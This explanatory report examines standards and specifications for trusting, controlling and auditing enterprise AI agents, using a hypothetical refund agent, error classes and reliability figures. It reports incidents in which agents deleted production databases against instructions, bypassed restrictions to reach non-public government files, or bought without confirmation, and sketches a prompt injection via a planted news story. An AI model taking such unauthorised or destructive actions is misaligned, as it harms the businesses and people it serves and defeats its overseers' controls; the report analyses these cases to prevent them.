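# Standards for trusting, controlling and auditing enterprise AI agents, and whether they reduce failures

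## What does it mean to trust, control and audit an AI agent?

An AI agent is a system in which a language model (the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out over several steps. Companies use agents to write code, process documents and answer customers, which requires giving them access to customer records, internal tools and sometimes money. A company wants to limit what an agent can do with this access and to find out afterwards what it did. The company may also have to convince a customer, an insurer or a regulator that it can do both.

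Software vendors, standards bodies and governments are now writing common specifications for trusting, controlling and auditing AI agents. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched a programme to support industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity, according to NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*. Whether such specifications make agents fail less, or only change how they fail, depends on what counts as a failure and what each kind of specification can ensure.

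### One refund, step by step

As a hypothetical example, an online shop uses an agent to handle refunds. Real firms run similar systems. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes customer-facing agents that do narrow, high-volume jobs and follow a handbook of standard procedures.

A customer tells a shop that her kettle arrived cracked and asks for a refund. The *harness*, the software around the model, combines the shop's refund rules, her message and a description of each available tool into one text and passes it to the model. The model can only produce text, so it cannot open the order database itself. Instead, it writes a *tool call*, a structured request to run a function, in this case `look_up_order` with the argument `order_id: 48213`. The harness runs the function and adds the result to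 the text: one kettle, £40, delivered six days ago. Given the updated text, the model writes a second call, `issue_refund`, with an order number, an amount and a reason. The harness sends this call to the payment system, and £40 leaves the shop's account. This transfer is the final action and the first step that changes anything outside the agent. The model then writes a reply to the customer, and the run ends.

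Reid and colleagues describe this cycle as plan, act, observe, repeat, and they do not count a system without it as an agent. They use *principal* for the person or organisation on whose authority the agent acts, and *trace* for the recorded sequence of inputs, intermediate reasoning, tool calls and results. Here the principal is the shop; the customer makes requests but grants no authority.

The more an agent may do on its own, the more trust, control and auditing matter. *Designing Intelligent Enterprise Agents* (deVadoss, 2026) proposes five levels of autonomy. At the first level, the refund agent would only look up information and explain it. At the second, it would draft a recommendation and an employee would issue the refund. At the third, it would fill in the refund form for an employee to approve. At the fourth, it would pay small or reversible refunds itself, within a policy and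 a budget. At the fifth, it would run high-impact processes under continuous monitoring. A wrong amount in a draft takes an employee a minute to correct, but if the agent pays refunds itself, the same error loses the shop money, perhaps many times before anyone checks.

### Trust, control and audit come apart

One definition of trust in NIST's glossary is confidence that another element will behave as expected. Because confidence can be misplaced, Reid and colleagues separate trust, a stance that one party takes, from trustworthiness, the property that warrants it. The sense that matters to a company combines the two as a *justified* expectation of behaviour. The shop trusts its agent in this sense if it has grounds, such as results on several thousand past cases, for expecting the agent to follow the refund rules.

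Control is the power to limit, stop or reverse an agent's actions. A £50 ceiling in the payment system limits what the agent can refund, and a switch that cuts the agent off from its tools stops it. A rule that holds every refund for a day before the money moves gives an employee time to reverse it. An employee who must approve 2,000 refunds a day probably doesn't have much control, even with a button to approve or reject each one.

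An audit reconstructs an agent's actions afterwards and judges them. It uses an audit trail, which NIST's *audit trail* entry defines as a chronological record sufficient to reconstruct and examine a sequence of events. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a NIST introduction to the field, gives the international definition of an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process of obtaining records and assessing them objectively against requirements. Keeping a log of an agent's refunds is therefore not enough for an audit, because someone must also compare the log with the refund rules.

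The shop could have any one of these without the other two:

- **Trust alone.** The agent did very well on a large and realistic set of test cases, so the shop gives it unlimited access to the payment system and keeps no log. The expectation has good grounds. If the refund rules change next month and the agent goes on applying the old ones, the shop has no means of noticing and no ceiling on the loss.
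- **Control alone.** The shop installs an agent that it has never tested, behind a £50 ceiling and a daily limit, and again keeps no log. It has no reason to expect correct refunds, but it knows the most it can lose in a day.
- **Audit alone.** An untested agent runs without limits while the harness records everything. At the end of the month an accountant finds 300 refunds to people who had returned nothing. She can say exactly how each one came about, and the money is gone.

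In practice, trust, control and auditing depend on one another. An audit of past refunds is among the better grounds for trust, and many controls depend on accurate records. *Assurance* is evidence that a system meets stated requirements, usually checked by someone other than the developer. Reid and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for activities that check whether the controls work. Testing whether the £50 ceiling blocks a £51 refund is assurance in their sense, but it doesn't measure how often the agent picks the right amount.

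### Specifications, standards and certificates

*Concepts, terms, definitions*, from the Croatian Standards Institute (HZN), defines a technical specification as a document that prescribes technical requirements for a product, process or service. Anyone can write and publish one. Under the international definition that Carnahan and Phelps use, a standard must also be established by consensus and approved by a recognised body, for common and repeated use. Engineers often call any popular specification a standard, which blurs the difference between wide use and formal agreement.

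A guideline, such as "Refund agents should seek approval in unusual cases", gives advice that a product cannot strictly fail. "The system must refuse any `issue_refund` call above £50 that has no approval number" is a requirement, because a tester can send such a call and check that the system refuses it.

The *GLOSSARY of Conformance Terminology* from OASIS, a consortium that publishes software standards, defines conformance as an implementation fulfilling all the specified requirements. Conformance testing looks for violations. NIST's *conformance testing 101* explains that one failed test proves an implementation does not conform, but passing every test does not prove that it does, because it may violate the specification somewhere the tests did not reach. The shop's testers might try refunds of £51, £100 and £5,000, see all three refused, and never try a negative amount.

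A system can also conform to a requirement that doesn't achieve its purpose. For example, two refunds of £45 on one order obey the £50 rule. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a coffee pot, where a standard that covers only the safety of the cord gives no confidence in the heating element. They also distinguish design standards, which specify how to build a thing, from performance standards, which specify what it must do. A design standard for water pipes might require a given gauge of copper, while a performance standard would accept any material that withstands a given pressure. A format for tool calls is closer to a design standard. It fixes the shape of a refund request, but a badly chosen refund can still fit that shape.

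A supplier's declaration is a maker's statement that its product conforms to requirements. Certification is the same kind of statement from an independent third party. Test results alone are neither. A certificate can also cover how an organisation manages its work, without any product being tested. Certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, are of this type.

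### Five layers of specification

Documents about "trustworthy agents" often cover different parts of the system. Sorting them into five layers makes it easier to see which failures each one could prevent.

| Layer | What a specification here fixes | In the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tool and agent interfaces | How an agent finds tools or other agents and exchanges messages with them | Which fields must `issue_refund` contain? |
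| Identity and permission | Who the agent is, for whom it acts, what it may do | May this agent pay refunds for this shop? |
| Runtime control | When software checks an action, and what happens on a refusal | Who stops a £400 refund before it goes out? |
| Records | What to store about each action, and in what form | Can an accountant rebuild the case in a year's time? |
| Organisational management | Duties, risk reviews, responsibility | Who answers for the agent and decides to retire it? |

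The first layer includes the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol that agents use to discover and call outside tools, and Agent2Agent, a protocol for messages between agents. The Agent Control Specification, which covers checks on an agent's actions while it runs, belongs to the third layer, and ISO/IEC 42001 belongs to the fifth.

A document written for one layer rarely covers another. deVadoss calls MCP and Agent2Agent useful carriers that do not by themselves solve authorisation, policy, provenance or accountability. *Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare* (Prakash, Lind and Sisodia, 2026) compares existing frameworks and finds similar gaps in several. Credential formats let an agent prove selected facts about itself but leave the company's own policies undefined. NIST's general framework for managing AI risk covers the whole life of a system but lacks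 specifics on agent identity, authorisation at run time and audit. The comparison is not exhaustive, since Prakash and colleagues chose their sources by purpose rather than by systematic search and were arguing for their own framework. Still, the gaps they list mostly follow from what each document was meant to cover.

### Four kinds of error

*Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents* (Sigdel and Baral, 2026) distinguishes three ways a tool call can go wrong, and enterprises need to distinguish a fourth.

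An **interface error** is a call that breaks the tool's declared input format, such as writing "forty pounds" where the refund tool requires a number. An **execution error** is a well-formed call that cannot run, for example because the order number does not exist. A **semantic error** is a well-formed call that runs but is wrong for the task, such as refunding the whole order when only the lid was broken. An **authority error** is an action the agent was able to take but had no permission for, such as paying £400 without the manager's signature the rules require, because the payment system does not check for one. An authority error can still give the right answer to the task, since the customer may have been owed £400.

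Interface and execution errors normally produce an error message. Semantic and authority errors can occur without one, even when agents share a format. In an example from Reid and colleagues, two companies' agents exchange an order for coffee with a quantity of 18 and a delivery date of 03-07-2026. Every field is valid, but one side reads the order as 18 bags on 7 March and the other as 18 crates on 3 July.

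Whether an error is semantic or an interface error also depends on how strict the format is. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, reports another scheme, ToolScan, which has seven types of error, including "incorrect argument values". A mistaken refund of £4,000 is an error of this type. If the format allows any positive number, this is a semantic error and the money goes out, but if the format caps the amount at £50, the same call is an interface error and the tool rejects it.

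### Telling reduction from displacement

A specification *reduces* errors if, on the same work, the total number of errors across all four classes, or the total harm they do, falls. It *shifts* errors if one class shrinks while another grows. Both can happen at once. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 tool calls, of which 80 are malformed and 50 are valid but wrong. The company adopts a stricter format, and malformed calls fall to 20. Of the 60 calls that are now valid, six are wrong, so valid but wrong calls rise to 56 while the total for the two classes falls from 130 to 76.

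| | Old format | Stricter format |
|---|---|---|
| Malformed calls, which the tool rejects | 80 | 20 |
| Valid but wrong calls, which execute | 50 | 56 |
| All errors | 130 | 76 |
| Correct calls | 870 | 924 |

Total errors fall by 54, or about 42 per cent, but six more wrong calls execute, sending refunds to the wrong people. Reporting only the fall in total errors would be accurate but would omit those refunds. If the format lets *r* calls execute that would otherwise have failed, and a fraction *q* of them are wrong, total errors fall by *r*(1 − *q*) and executed errors rise by *rq*.

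The stricter format has replaced 60 rejected calls with 54 correct ones and six wrong ones. Counting only the cost of errors, the company is better off if an executed mistake costs less than ten times (1/*q*) as much as a rejected call. That seems unlikely for a refund, since a rejection may cost a fraction of a penny in computing time. But the 54 correct calls also have value, which depends on what the agent used to do after a rejection. If it gave up, the stricter format has produced 54 good actions that would never have taken place. If it tried again until a call went through, most of those good actions, and perhaps most of the six bad ones, would have happened anyway, and the gain is mainly speed.

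A fair test therefore has to follow whole tasks as well as calls, because a fall in malformed calls alone would not show that the specification reduces failures. It should compare the same tasks with and without the specification, count all four classes of error, and report separately how many tasks ended correctly and how many wrong or unauthorised actions took effect.

Sigdel and Baral ran a small experiment close to this design, although it did not measure authority errors. They gave a model eight software-diagnosis tasks and described the same tools either in prose or in JSON Schema, a machine-checkable notation for fields and permitted values. With the schema, the mean number of malformed calls fell from 5.39 to 3.72 and execution errors fell from 0.54 to zero, but semantic errors, which are valid calls that did not help, rose from 0.93 to 3.03. The total therefore barely changed, from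 6.86 to 6.75. The model completed no task with either description.

This is an almost pure case of displacement, and the choice of model largely explains it. Sigdel and Baral used a single model with half a billion parameters, tiny by current standards, and allowed it between three and twelve steps, seven on average. Nearly every step went wrong in every format, so a call that was no longer malformed still had little chance of being right. In the terms of the invented example, *q* was close to one. It should be far lower for the much stronger models that companies deploy, but only trials on those models can show how much lower.

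## How do agents fail in deployment?

Most of what the public knows about AI agent failures in deployment comes from incidents that a company, a journalist or a government chose to disclose. These reports show what can go wrong, but not how often. Surveys of developers and repeated tests of the same agent on the same task provide some data on frequency.

### Four incidents

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software handles bookings and customer records for car rental firms. The agent ran in Cursor, a code editor, on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. According to Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously*, the agent was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it hit a problem with login credentials. It tried to fix the problem by sending a deletion request to Railway,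 the cloud company that hosted PocketOS's data. That request deleted both the live database and its backups, which were on the same storage volume. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that the deletion took nine seconds and that some rental firms could not find records for customers who had arrived to collect their cars.

Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything. The access token it used was meant for a limited purpose but carried broad permissions, and Railway did not ask for confirmation. Reports disagree on how the agent got the token. Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) reports that PocketOS granted it access, while The Indian Express' *‘No warning, no confirmation’* reports that the agent found the token stored elsewhere in the system. They also disagree on the damage. Geo News' *AI agent goes rogue, deletes entire production database of company*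 reports a recovery after two days, but The Indian Express and Techzine describe lasting gaps in the data. Nearly all of this information comes from PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, who had called in lawyers and had reason to emphasize his suppliers' role.

The press emphasized a written apology in which the agent listed the rules it had broken. The model wrote this afterwards, when staff asked for an explanation, so it is weak evidence of what caused the deletion. One of the rules, as Business Today quotes it, prohibited destructive commands in git, a tool for tracking versions of code, unless the user requested them. A storage volume is not part of git, so the rule as worded did not cover deleting one. Crane concluded that system prompts, the standing instructions to a model, are "advisory, not enforcing".

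*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier case from 2025, in which an AI assistant from Replit, a coding platform, deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. As at PocketOS, the agent was technically able to do what its instructions ruled out. The paper also mentions that OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without the required user confirmation.

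A third deletion may not have been an agent's fault. In October 2026, the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that the production company Mastiff had given an AI agent access to its server shortly before the finished edit of a reality show disappeared. The broadcaster, TV4, confirmed the loss but attributed it to human factors and a failed backup, according to Digital Trends' *A TV show’s entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent*. The raw footage survived, so the producers can edit the season again, but the premiere moved from 22 November to 2027. TV4 has kept the details of its investigation private, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*. There is no public record of what issued the delete command, so outsiders can't tell whether the agent failed.

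Later that autumn, an agent deleted a law professor's syllabus and a year of his lecture notes after he asked it to update page numbers. He recovered the files from Dropbox, a file storage service, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. His agent made much the same kind of mistake as the agent at PocketOS, but because he had a backup, the harm was limited to an unpleasant lunch break.

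The fourth incident involved an AI laboratory's own agent rather than one a company had deployed in its business. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending gained access to non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the agent bypassed restrictions to do so. OpenAI said its models were trying to look up answers and took actions the company did not intend. It also said it had found no evidence of access to patient records.

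The government's systems did not detect the breach. OpenAI has since said it identified activity involving several Australian government websites and services. It told the government on 10 September, more than two months after the breach. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, criticised the delay and said an investigation would also examine why the government had missed it. No control at OpenAI or in the government is known to have ended the access early.

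### What collections of failures count

Cyera, a security company, studied 7,246 public reports of incidents from September 2023 to May 2026. According to a Russian news summary, РИАМО's *ИИ-агенты навредили компаниям в 188 случаях без взлома*, 344 cases involved companies, 137 of those caused actual damage, and 65 of the 137 involved deleted data. In nearly all cases the agent could use a command line or a code repository and did not ask for confirmation before dangerous commands. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* advertises 188 cases of damage without an attacker, so the two totals must be based on different definitions of damage.

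Deletions probably feature heavily in this count because people notice when a database disappears, whereas an agent that approves slightly wrong invoices for a year may never make the news. The mix of incidents also depends on what the collector is looking for. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) mentions another catalogue, of 63 production incidents, made up of runaway loops, endless retries and exhausted budgets. Neither list can be used to estimate how often agents fail.

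Researchers can avoid some of this bias by reading complete traces instead of news reports. The best-known attempt is the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which Cemri and colleagues published in 2025. It covers systems in which several agents split a task, such as one writing code and another reviewing it. The researchers read more than 200 traces from seven software frameworks and built their categories from the failures they found. They counted a run as a failure if the system did not achieve the task's objective.

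To check that the categories were clear, three annotators independently labelled 15 traces. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.88, meaning they achieved 88 per cent of the agreement possible beyond chance. That's high, although 15 traces is a small test. Cemri and colleagues also built a pipeline that uses a language model to label further traces.

The taxonomy has 14 types of failure in three groups. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* reports the shares below. In the hypothetical examples, the refund shop splits its work between several agents.

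| Group | Share of failures | In the refund shop |
|---|---|---|
| Specification issues | 41.77% | The instructions don't make clear which agent may approve a refund |
| Inter-agent misalignment | 36.94% | One agent learns that only the lid broke and doesn't pass this on |
| Task verification | 21.30% | A checking agent confirms that a payment went out but ignores the amount |

"Specification" here means the prompts and role descriptions inside one system, not a specification shared between companies, so the first row is not an estimate of what standards could prevent. A common message format might help with some failures in the second row if agents lose information because they have no agreed field for it, but it would do little if an agent has the field and leaves it empty.

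The shares also can't show how much the success rate would rise if one group disappeared, because a failed run may have several causes and the same faults may occur in runs that succeed. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), a newer taxonomy, allows several labels per failure because a failure may have more than one cause. It too examines only runs with a wrong result, so it leaves out problems in successful ones, a limitation stated in its conclusion.

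### How companies keep agents working

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) give the fullest account of deployed agents in *Measuring Agents in Production*. Between April and November 2025 they interviewed 20 teams that had deployed agents and surveyed 306 practitioners, 86 of whom had a system in production or in a pilot. Practitioners most often ranked core technical performance, which includes reliability, as their top challenge (38 per cent, against 17 per cent for compliance and 3 per cent for governance).

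The teams cope mainly by limiting what agents can do on their own. In the survey, 68 per cent of deployed agents take at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 47 per cent take fewer than five. Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams fix the sequence of tasks in advance and leave the agent to complete each one. Some agents can only read data, such as one that writes reports on faults in live systems but leaves the repairs to engineers. Others work in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system, until their changes have passed rule-based checks. About half of the deployed agents serve a company's own employees, where mistakes do less harm and experts are close at hand.

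Three problems recurred in the interviews. Teams lacked good test sets and had to rely on expert review. Errors became more common as tasks grew more complex, particularly when an agent had to combine different kinds of data. Older company systems, with their own security and compliance rules, limited what agents could do. Some teams also kept old models running because newer ones broke their workflows.

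These findings describe what surviving deployments have in common. Pan and colleagues sought out successful systems, found many participants through their own professional networks, and had no comparison group of similar agents without step limits, so the study can't show how many failures the limits prevent. Its percentages also date from 2025. It does show that developers who had to make an agent dependable usually restricted it and kept a person involved.

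### Why average success misleads

Short runs are appealing largely because each added step is another chance to fail. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, and one failed step ruins the task, a task of *n* steps succeeds with probability *pⁿ*.

| Success per step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 8% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 61% |
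| 99.9% | 99.5% | 99% | 95% |

An agent that gets 99 per cent of its steps right fails about 40 per cent of 50-step tasks. To complete 90 per cent of them, it would need to get nearly 99.8 per cent of its steps right. Having a competent person check its work every ten steps is often easier than reaching that accuracy.

The formula holds if each step has the same chance of success given that every earlier step succeeded. Real agents do not meet this condition. Later steps may be harder because the model has more text to keep track of, which would put the true figure below 61 per cent. An agent may also notice and repair its errors. If it repairs half of them, the effective success rate per step rises to 99.5 per cent, and the agent completes the 50-step task about 78 per cent of the time.

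Errors can also cluster in a few runs. If one run in a hundred starts from a wrong assumption and gets every step wrong, while the other 99 are perfect, the success rate is 99 per cent for both individual steps and whole tasks.

The same problem arises when an agent repeats a task. An agent with a 90 per cent chance of success on each attempt succeeds eight times in a row only about 43 per cent of the time (0.9⁸). This again assumes that the attempts are independent, which they are not if a shared fault, such as an outage at a tool provider, affects several runs. It also assumes that 90 per cent is the success rate on this particular task, whereas test results usually give an average over many tasks. If the agent always solves nine tenths of the tasks and never solves the rest, it passes eight attempts in a row on 90 per cent of them. If half the tasks have a success rate of 100 per cent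 and half have 80 per cent, the figure is 58 per cent. With independent attempts and a 90 per cent average, the figure is lowest, at 43 per cent, when every task has the same success rate.

A company would much rather have an agent that always fails on the same tenth of tasks than one that fails unpredictably, because it can send those tasks to a person. Rabanser and colleagues measure this consistency with a score. They run each task several times, take the share *p* of successful runs, calculate (2*p* − 1)², and average the result over all tasks. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and a task that succeeds half the time scores 0. An agent with an average success rate of 80 per cent therefore scores 1 if it always solves the same four fifths of tasks and always fails the rest, but about 0.36 if it has an 80 per cent chance on every task.

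The researchers tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks, with five runs per task. GAIA has 165 research tasks that require browsing the web and working with files. τ-bench simulates customer service, including refunds, and they used only the 26 tasks whose answer keys had passed an independent check. They also reworded the instructions, changed the data formats and deliberately made some tools fail.

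Accuracy rose considerably over the two years, but overall reliability, which combines consistency, robustness and how well the models predicted their own success, improved only slightly. It improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. Models that could solve a task often did not solve it on every attempt, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most models coped well with broken tools and changed formats, but many were sensitive to how the instructions were worded. This is a problem for customer-facing agents because customers phrase the same request differently.

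Rabanser and colleagues left safety out of the combined score because an average can hide a rare disaster. On τ-bench, the newest models broke the rules much less often than older ones, and serious violations were rare. The most common violation was a wrong charge or refund. The study used two benchmarks with one harness each, which is a narrow basis for claims about all agents, and a language model judged the violations. The gap between accuracy and consistency still matters, because a company that tests its agent only once per task would miss it.

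### Which failures could a common specification have prevented?

The table sorts the incidents by the four classes of error: interface, execution, semantic and authority. The last column is a judgement about what a specification could have required. Such a requirement would have helped only if the companies involved had implemented it.

| Incident | Class of error | What a specification could have required |
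|---|---|---|
| PocketOS database | Authority, after a wrong guess about what the deletion would affect | A narrow token; approval before the host deletes live data |
| Replit database | Authority | Approval before destructive database commands |
| Operator purchase | Authority | A payment step that cannot run without the user's approval |
| Medicare portal | Authority | Enforced limits on what the agent may open; prompt notice to those affected |
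| Lecture notes | Semantic | Approval before deletion |
| Swedish TV season | Unknown | A record of every delete command, which would at least settle the cause |

No interface or execution errors appear, partly because newspapers don't report error messages, but developers do complain about them. *An Empirical Study of Agent Developer Practices in AI Agent Frameworks* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) analysed 8,710 online discussions among developers. Tool problems, such as permission errors and mismatched software libraries, made up 14 per cent of reported problems, and conflicts between software versions affected over 23 per cent of projects. A common format could plausibly reduce these everyday problems, but it would not have prevented the PocketOS failure, because Railway could already read the agent's request.

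The authority errors are the best candidates for prevention, because software can check a permission without judging whether the action is wise. Cyera estimates that mandatory human approval of irreversible actions would have prevented most of its 344 company cases. Cyera sells protection for AI agents, and its estimate assumes that people would have read each request before approving it. Still, the estimate fits the PocketOS case, where a person who saw "delete live database" would very likely have refused.

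Where a check runs matters as much as the rule it enforces. If the harness checks only the tools on its own list, an agent with a command line and a stored token can send the same request directly to the cloud provider. A check at the provider's end covers both routes. This is an argument for a common specification, because PocketOS could not add a confirmation step to Railway's systems by itself. The Medicare case is harder to judge because the reports don't establish which restrictions the agent got around, though enforced limits in OpenAI's harness might have stopped it. A duty to notify would have shortened the delay but would not have prevented the access.

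Permission and format checks are less suited to catching semantic errors, such as a change to the wrong record. In *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI*, Sohail and Haider (2026) ran 25 trials in a working business application, with and without their own layer of checks between the model and the application. With the checks, the agent completed 23 tasks and took no unsafe action. Without them, it completed 17. The application's existing permission rules still caught most of the violations, but two changes to the wrong record got through. Neither a permission check nor a format check could catch these, because the user had permission to make such a change and the request was correctly formed.

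Sohail and Haider responded by making the agent ask which record the user meant and show the change for confirmation. They ran few trials and were testing their own product, but the two errors that got through were the same kind as the wrong refunds on τ-bench. A specification can require the agent to ask before it acts, but the person answering still has to know which record or amount is right.

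## Why do enterprises want common specifications instead of their own controls?

A company that runs AI agents can set up its own limits, logs and approval steps, but it can't make its suppliers follow them. PocketOS, for example, couldn't add a confirmation step to its cloud provider's systems. Companies also repeat work they could share, and they often buy agents without knowing how good the agents are. Some of these problems need an industry-wide specification, while others need only better organisation inside one company.

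These reasons matter more as agents spread. Pillsbury (2026), a law firm that advises companies on AI rules, describes a quick shift from experimenting with agents to deploying them across businesses, though it gives no figures.

A NIST consultation in early 2026 gathered opinions on missing controls, not a count of them. Respondents widely agreed that agents bring new security threats and that security worries hold back adoption, according to *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026). *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026) counted more than 80 substantive filings, and several filers called standards for logging and monitoring underdeveloped. Most of the filers were technology firms or trade associations, and many sell the controls they recommended. JPMorgan Chase and the American Bankers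 Association were among the few that speak mainly for users of agents.

### Writing each rule once

Suppose the refund shop adds one agent to pay supplier invoices and another to order stock. Three teams build the three agents, each with a different framework (a library of ready-made code for building agents). The shop wants all three agents to follow the same rule, that any payment above £50 needs a manager's approval.

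In announcing its Agent Control Specification, Microsoft describes the drawbacks of the usual ways to set rules for agents. Some teams put the rules in the system prompt, where the model reads them alongside customers' messages and may not follow them. Others write them into the application's code, which enforces them but makes them hard for security staff to find. Most frameworks have hooks where developers can insert checks, but the hooks differ, so each framework needs its own version of a rule. General policy engines apply written rules reliably, but they don't define when in an agent's run to apply them. Microsoft says its customers were adding checks throughout their code to make up for these problems.

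With 30 rules and three frameworks, the shop has 90 pieces of code to maintain. With a common format, it would have 30 rules and three adapters, each connecting the format to one framework. A common format helps most when a rule changes. Without one, if the shop lowers the ceiling to £40 and one team misses the message, two agents follow the new rule and the third keeps paying up to £50.

Microsoft demonstrates a shared policy with an agent that must not send email outside the company. A Python program and a Node program load the same policy file, and both block the same message. Both programs run the same core code, though, so their agreement doesn't show that two suppliers who each wrote their own implementation would reach the same decision.

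Developers elsewhere make similar complaints. In *The Auton Agentic AI Framework*, Cao, Chang and colleagues (2026) say that a company moving its agents to another programming language has to rewrite them, including their safety rules. Because those rules are in the code, compliance staff also struggle to check what an agent may do. In *The Missing Layer*, Kumar and Jha (2026) argue that every team builds its own audit format, policy language and monitoring, and that nobody can combine the results. They based this on reading about existing systems and left a structured survey for later. All of these developers propose their own format, and none of them measures how many hours of work the duplication adds or how many failures it causes.

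Without a common specification, a company could still give its security staff a single place to set and inspect policy. It could route every tool call through one internal gateway and write all its rules there, in any format it liked. The gateway stops helping when the company buys an agent that runs on the supplier's servers, or when the check has to run at a cloud provider. A supplier with 50 customers won't support 50 private formats, so for bought agents the company needs a format that its suppliers already use.

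Keeping rules in one place also doesn't help when nobody has written the rule that is needed. Kumar and Jha give a hypothetical example. A financial firm's assistant reads news stories and drafts emails for a manager to send. An attacker plants a story containing an instruction to recommend a money transfer. The assistant drafts the email, the busy manager sends it, and the client loses the money. The assistant had permission only to write drafts, and the logs recorded everything, but the firm had no rule that news stories may inform a summary and may not produce recommendations. A common format could help where a private gateway can't, because a firm that learned this lesson could publish the rule for others to load.

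### Buying an agent without seeing its quality

A buyer can compare prices and features, but it can't see how often an agent will refund the wrong person. A trial reveals common failures but is much less useful for finding rare ones. To be 95 per cent confident that an agent makes a serious mistake in fewer than one run in 1,000, a buyer needs about 3,000 test runs without one, since 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. Wallsten and Oh Lam report that researchers at Princeton told NIST that critical infrastructure needs reliability of 99.9 to 99.999 per cent. At the top of that range, the buyer would need about 300,000 such runs. Few buyers can afford that alone, but many could share the cost of one large test.

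Hidden quality can also drive good suppliers out of the market, a problem economists call adverse selection. Suppose half the agents on sale are good and worth £100,000 a year to a buyer, and half are poor and worth £40,000. A buyer who can't tell them apart will pay no more than the average, £70,000. If a good agent costs £80,000 a year to supply, its makers will stop selling it, leaving only poor agents on the market.

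If 90 per cent of good agents and 30 per cent of poor ones pass an independent assessment, three quarters of the agents that pass are good. A buyer will then pay up to £85,000 for one, so good suppliers can stay in the market. If 60 per cent of poor agents pass, the most a buyer will pay drops to £76,000 and the good suppliers leave again. A shared assessment therefore helps only if it separates good agents from poor ones fairly well, and a requirement that almost any product can meet won't do this.

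Buyers can also protect themselves by asking for references from existing customers or a contract that makes the supplier pay for losses. A large bank can demand both, but a shop with five employees probably can't, so the case for common specifications is stronger for small buyers. It is also stronger for qualities that a tester can check once for everyone, such as whether an agent obeys a spending limit. How well an agent handles refunds depends partly on each shop's rules and records, so each shop still has to test that itself.

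### A thousand reviews or twenty

Before a company gives an outside agent access to its data, it usually has to review the supplier. If 50 customers each review the same 20 suppliers, they carry out 1,000 reviews, and each supplier answers much the same questions 50 times. With a common set of requirements, one assessor could examine each supplier once, for a total of 20 assessments. Each customer would still need to check its own set-up briefly.

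The saving depends on how long each task takes. Suppose a separate review takes 40 hours, a shared assessment takes 120 because it has to satisfy everyone, and a local check takes 10.

| Suppliers that each customer considers | Separate reviews | Shared assessments and local checks |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40,000 hours | 12,400 hours |
| 3 | 6,000 hours | 3,900 hours |
| 1 | 2,000 hours | 2,900 hours |

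The 1,000 reviews are a maximum, because few customers consider every supplier. On these assumptions, sharing assessments saves time only if customers would otherwise carry out more than 80 reviews in total.

Many customers would probably skip a 40-hour review, or send out a questionnaire and file the answers. A shared assessment would give them a review they would otherwise have gone without, rather than save them 40 hours. However, all 50 customers would inherit whatever the single assessor misses, whereas 50 separate reviewers may notice different faults.

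Common specifications can reduce the checks an enterprise does itself, but can't eliminate them. An assessor can confirm that an agent respects the permissions on its access token, but only the customer knows whether it has issued a token that can delete the live database. Suppliers also change their models, sometimes several times a year, and after each change the old assessment may no longer apply.

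### The NIST initiative

On 17 February 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative, the US government's main effort to encourage common specifications for agents. NIST warned in its announcement that without confidence in agents and common ways to connect them, developers may face a fragmented market and slow adoption. Besides safety, the initiative aims to cement US dominance in the technology, according to the announcement.

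NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) sets out three "pillars" of work. Under the first, NIST holds technical meetings, looks for gaps in existing standards and writes voluntary guidelines to inform standards that industry develops. It also works to keep the United States influential in international standards bodies. The second supports open protocols, partly through National Science Foundation grants for the security of open-source software. The third funds research on how agents prove their identity, and on security tests that could help customers compare products.

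NIST has since published several documents on agents, some of them under related programmes:

- In May 2026 it released the summary by Riggs and colleagues, whose respondents wanted the government to offer practical guidance, help companies share information and promote standards.
- On 16 October it issued NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), written with two US security agencies. The ten practices cover incidents in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's controls. They run from technical safeguards and monitoring to shutting the agent down and notifying the government.
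- On 27 October Booth (2026), in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, set out principles for agent identity. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that an earlier concept paper had drawn more than 600 responses, and that NIST accepts that current standards don't yet meet every principle. A practice guide is still to come.

"Super intelligence" in the second title means AI in general. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, an executive order now directs federal agencies to use the term, and the NIST centre has changed its name to match.

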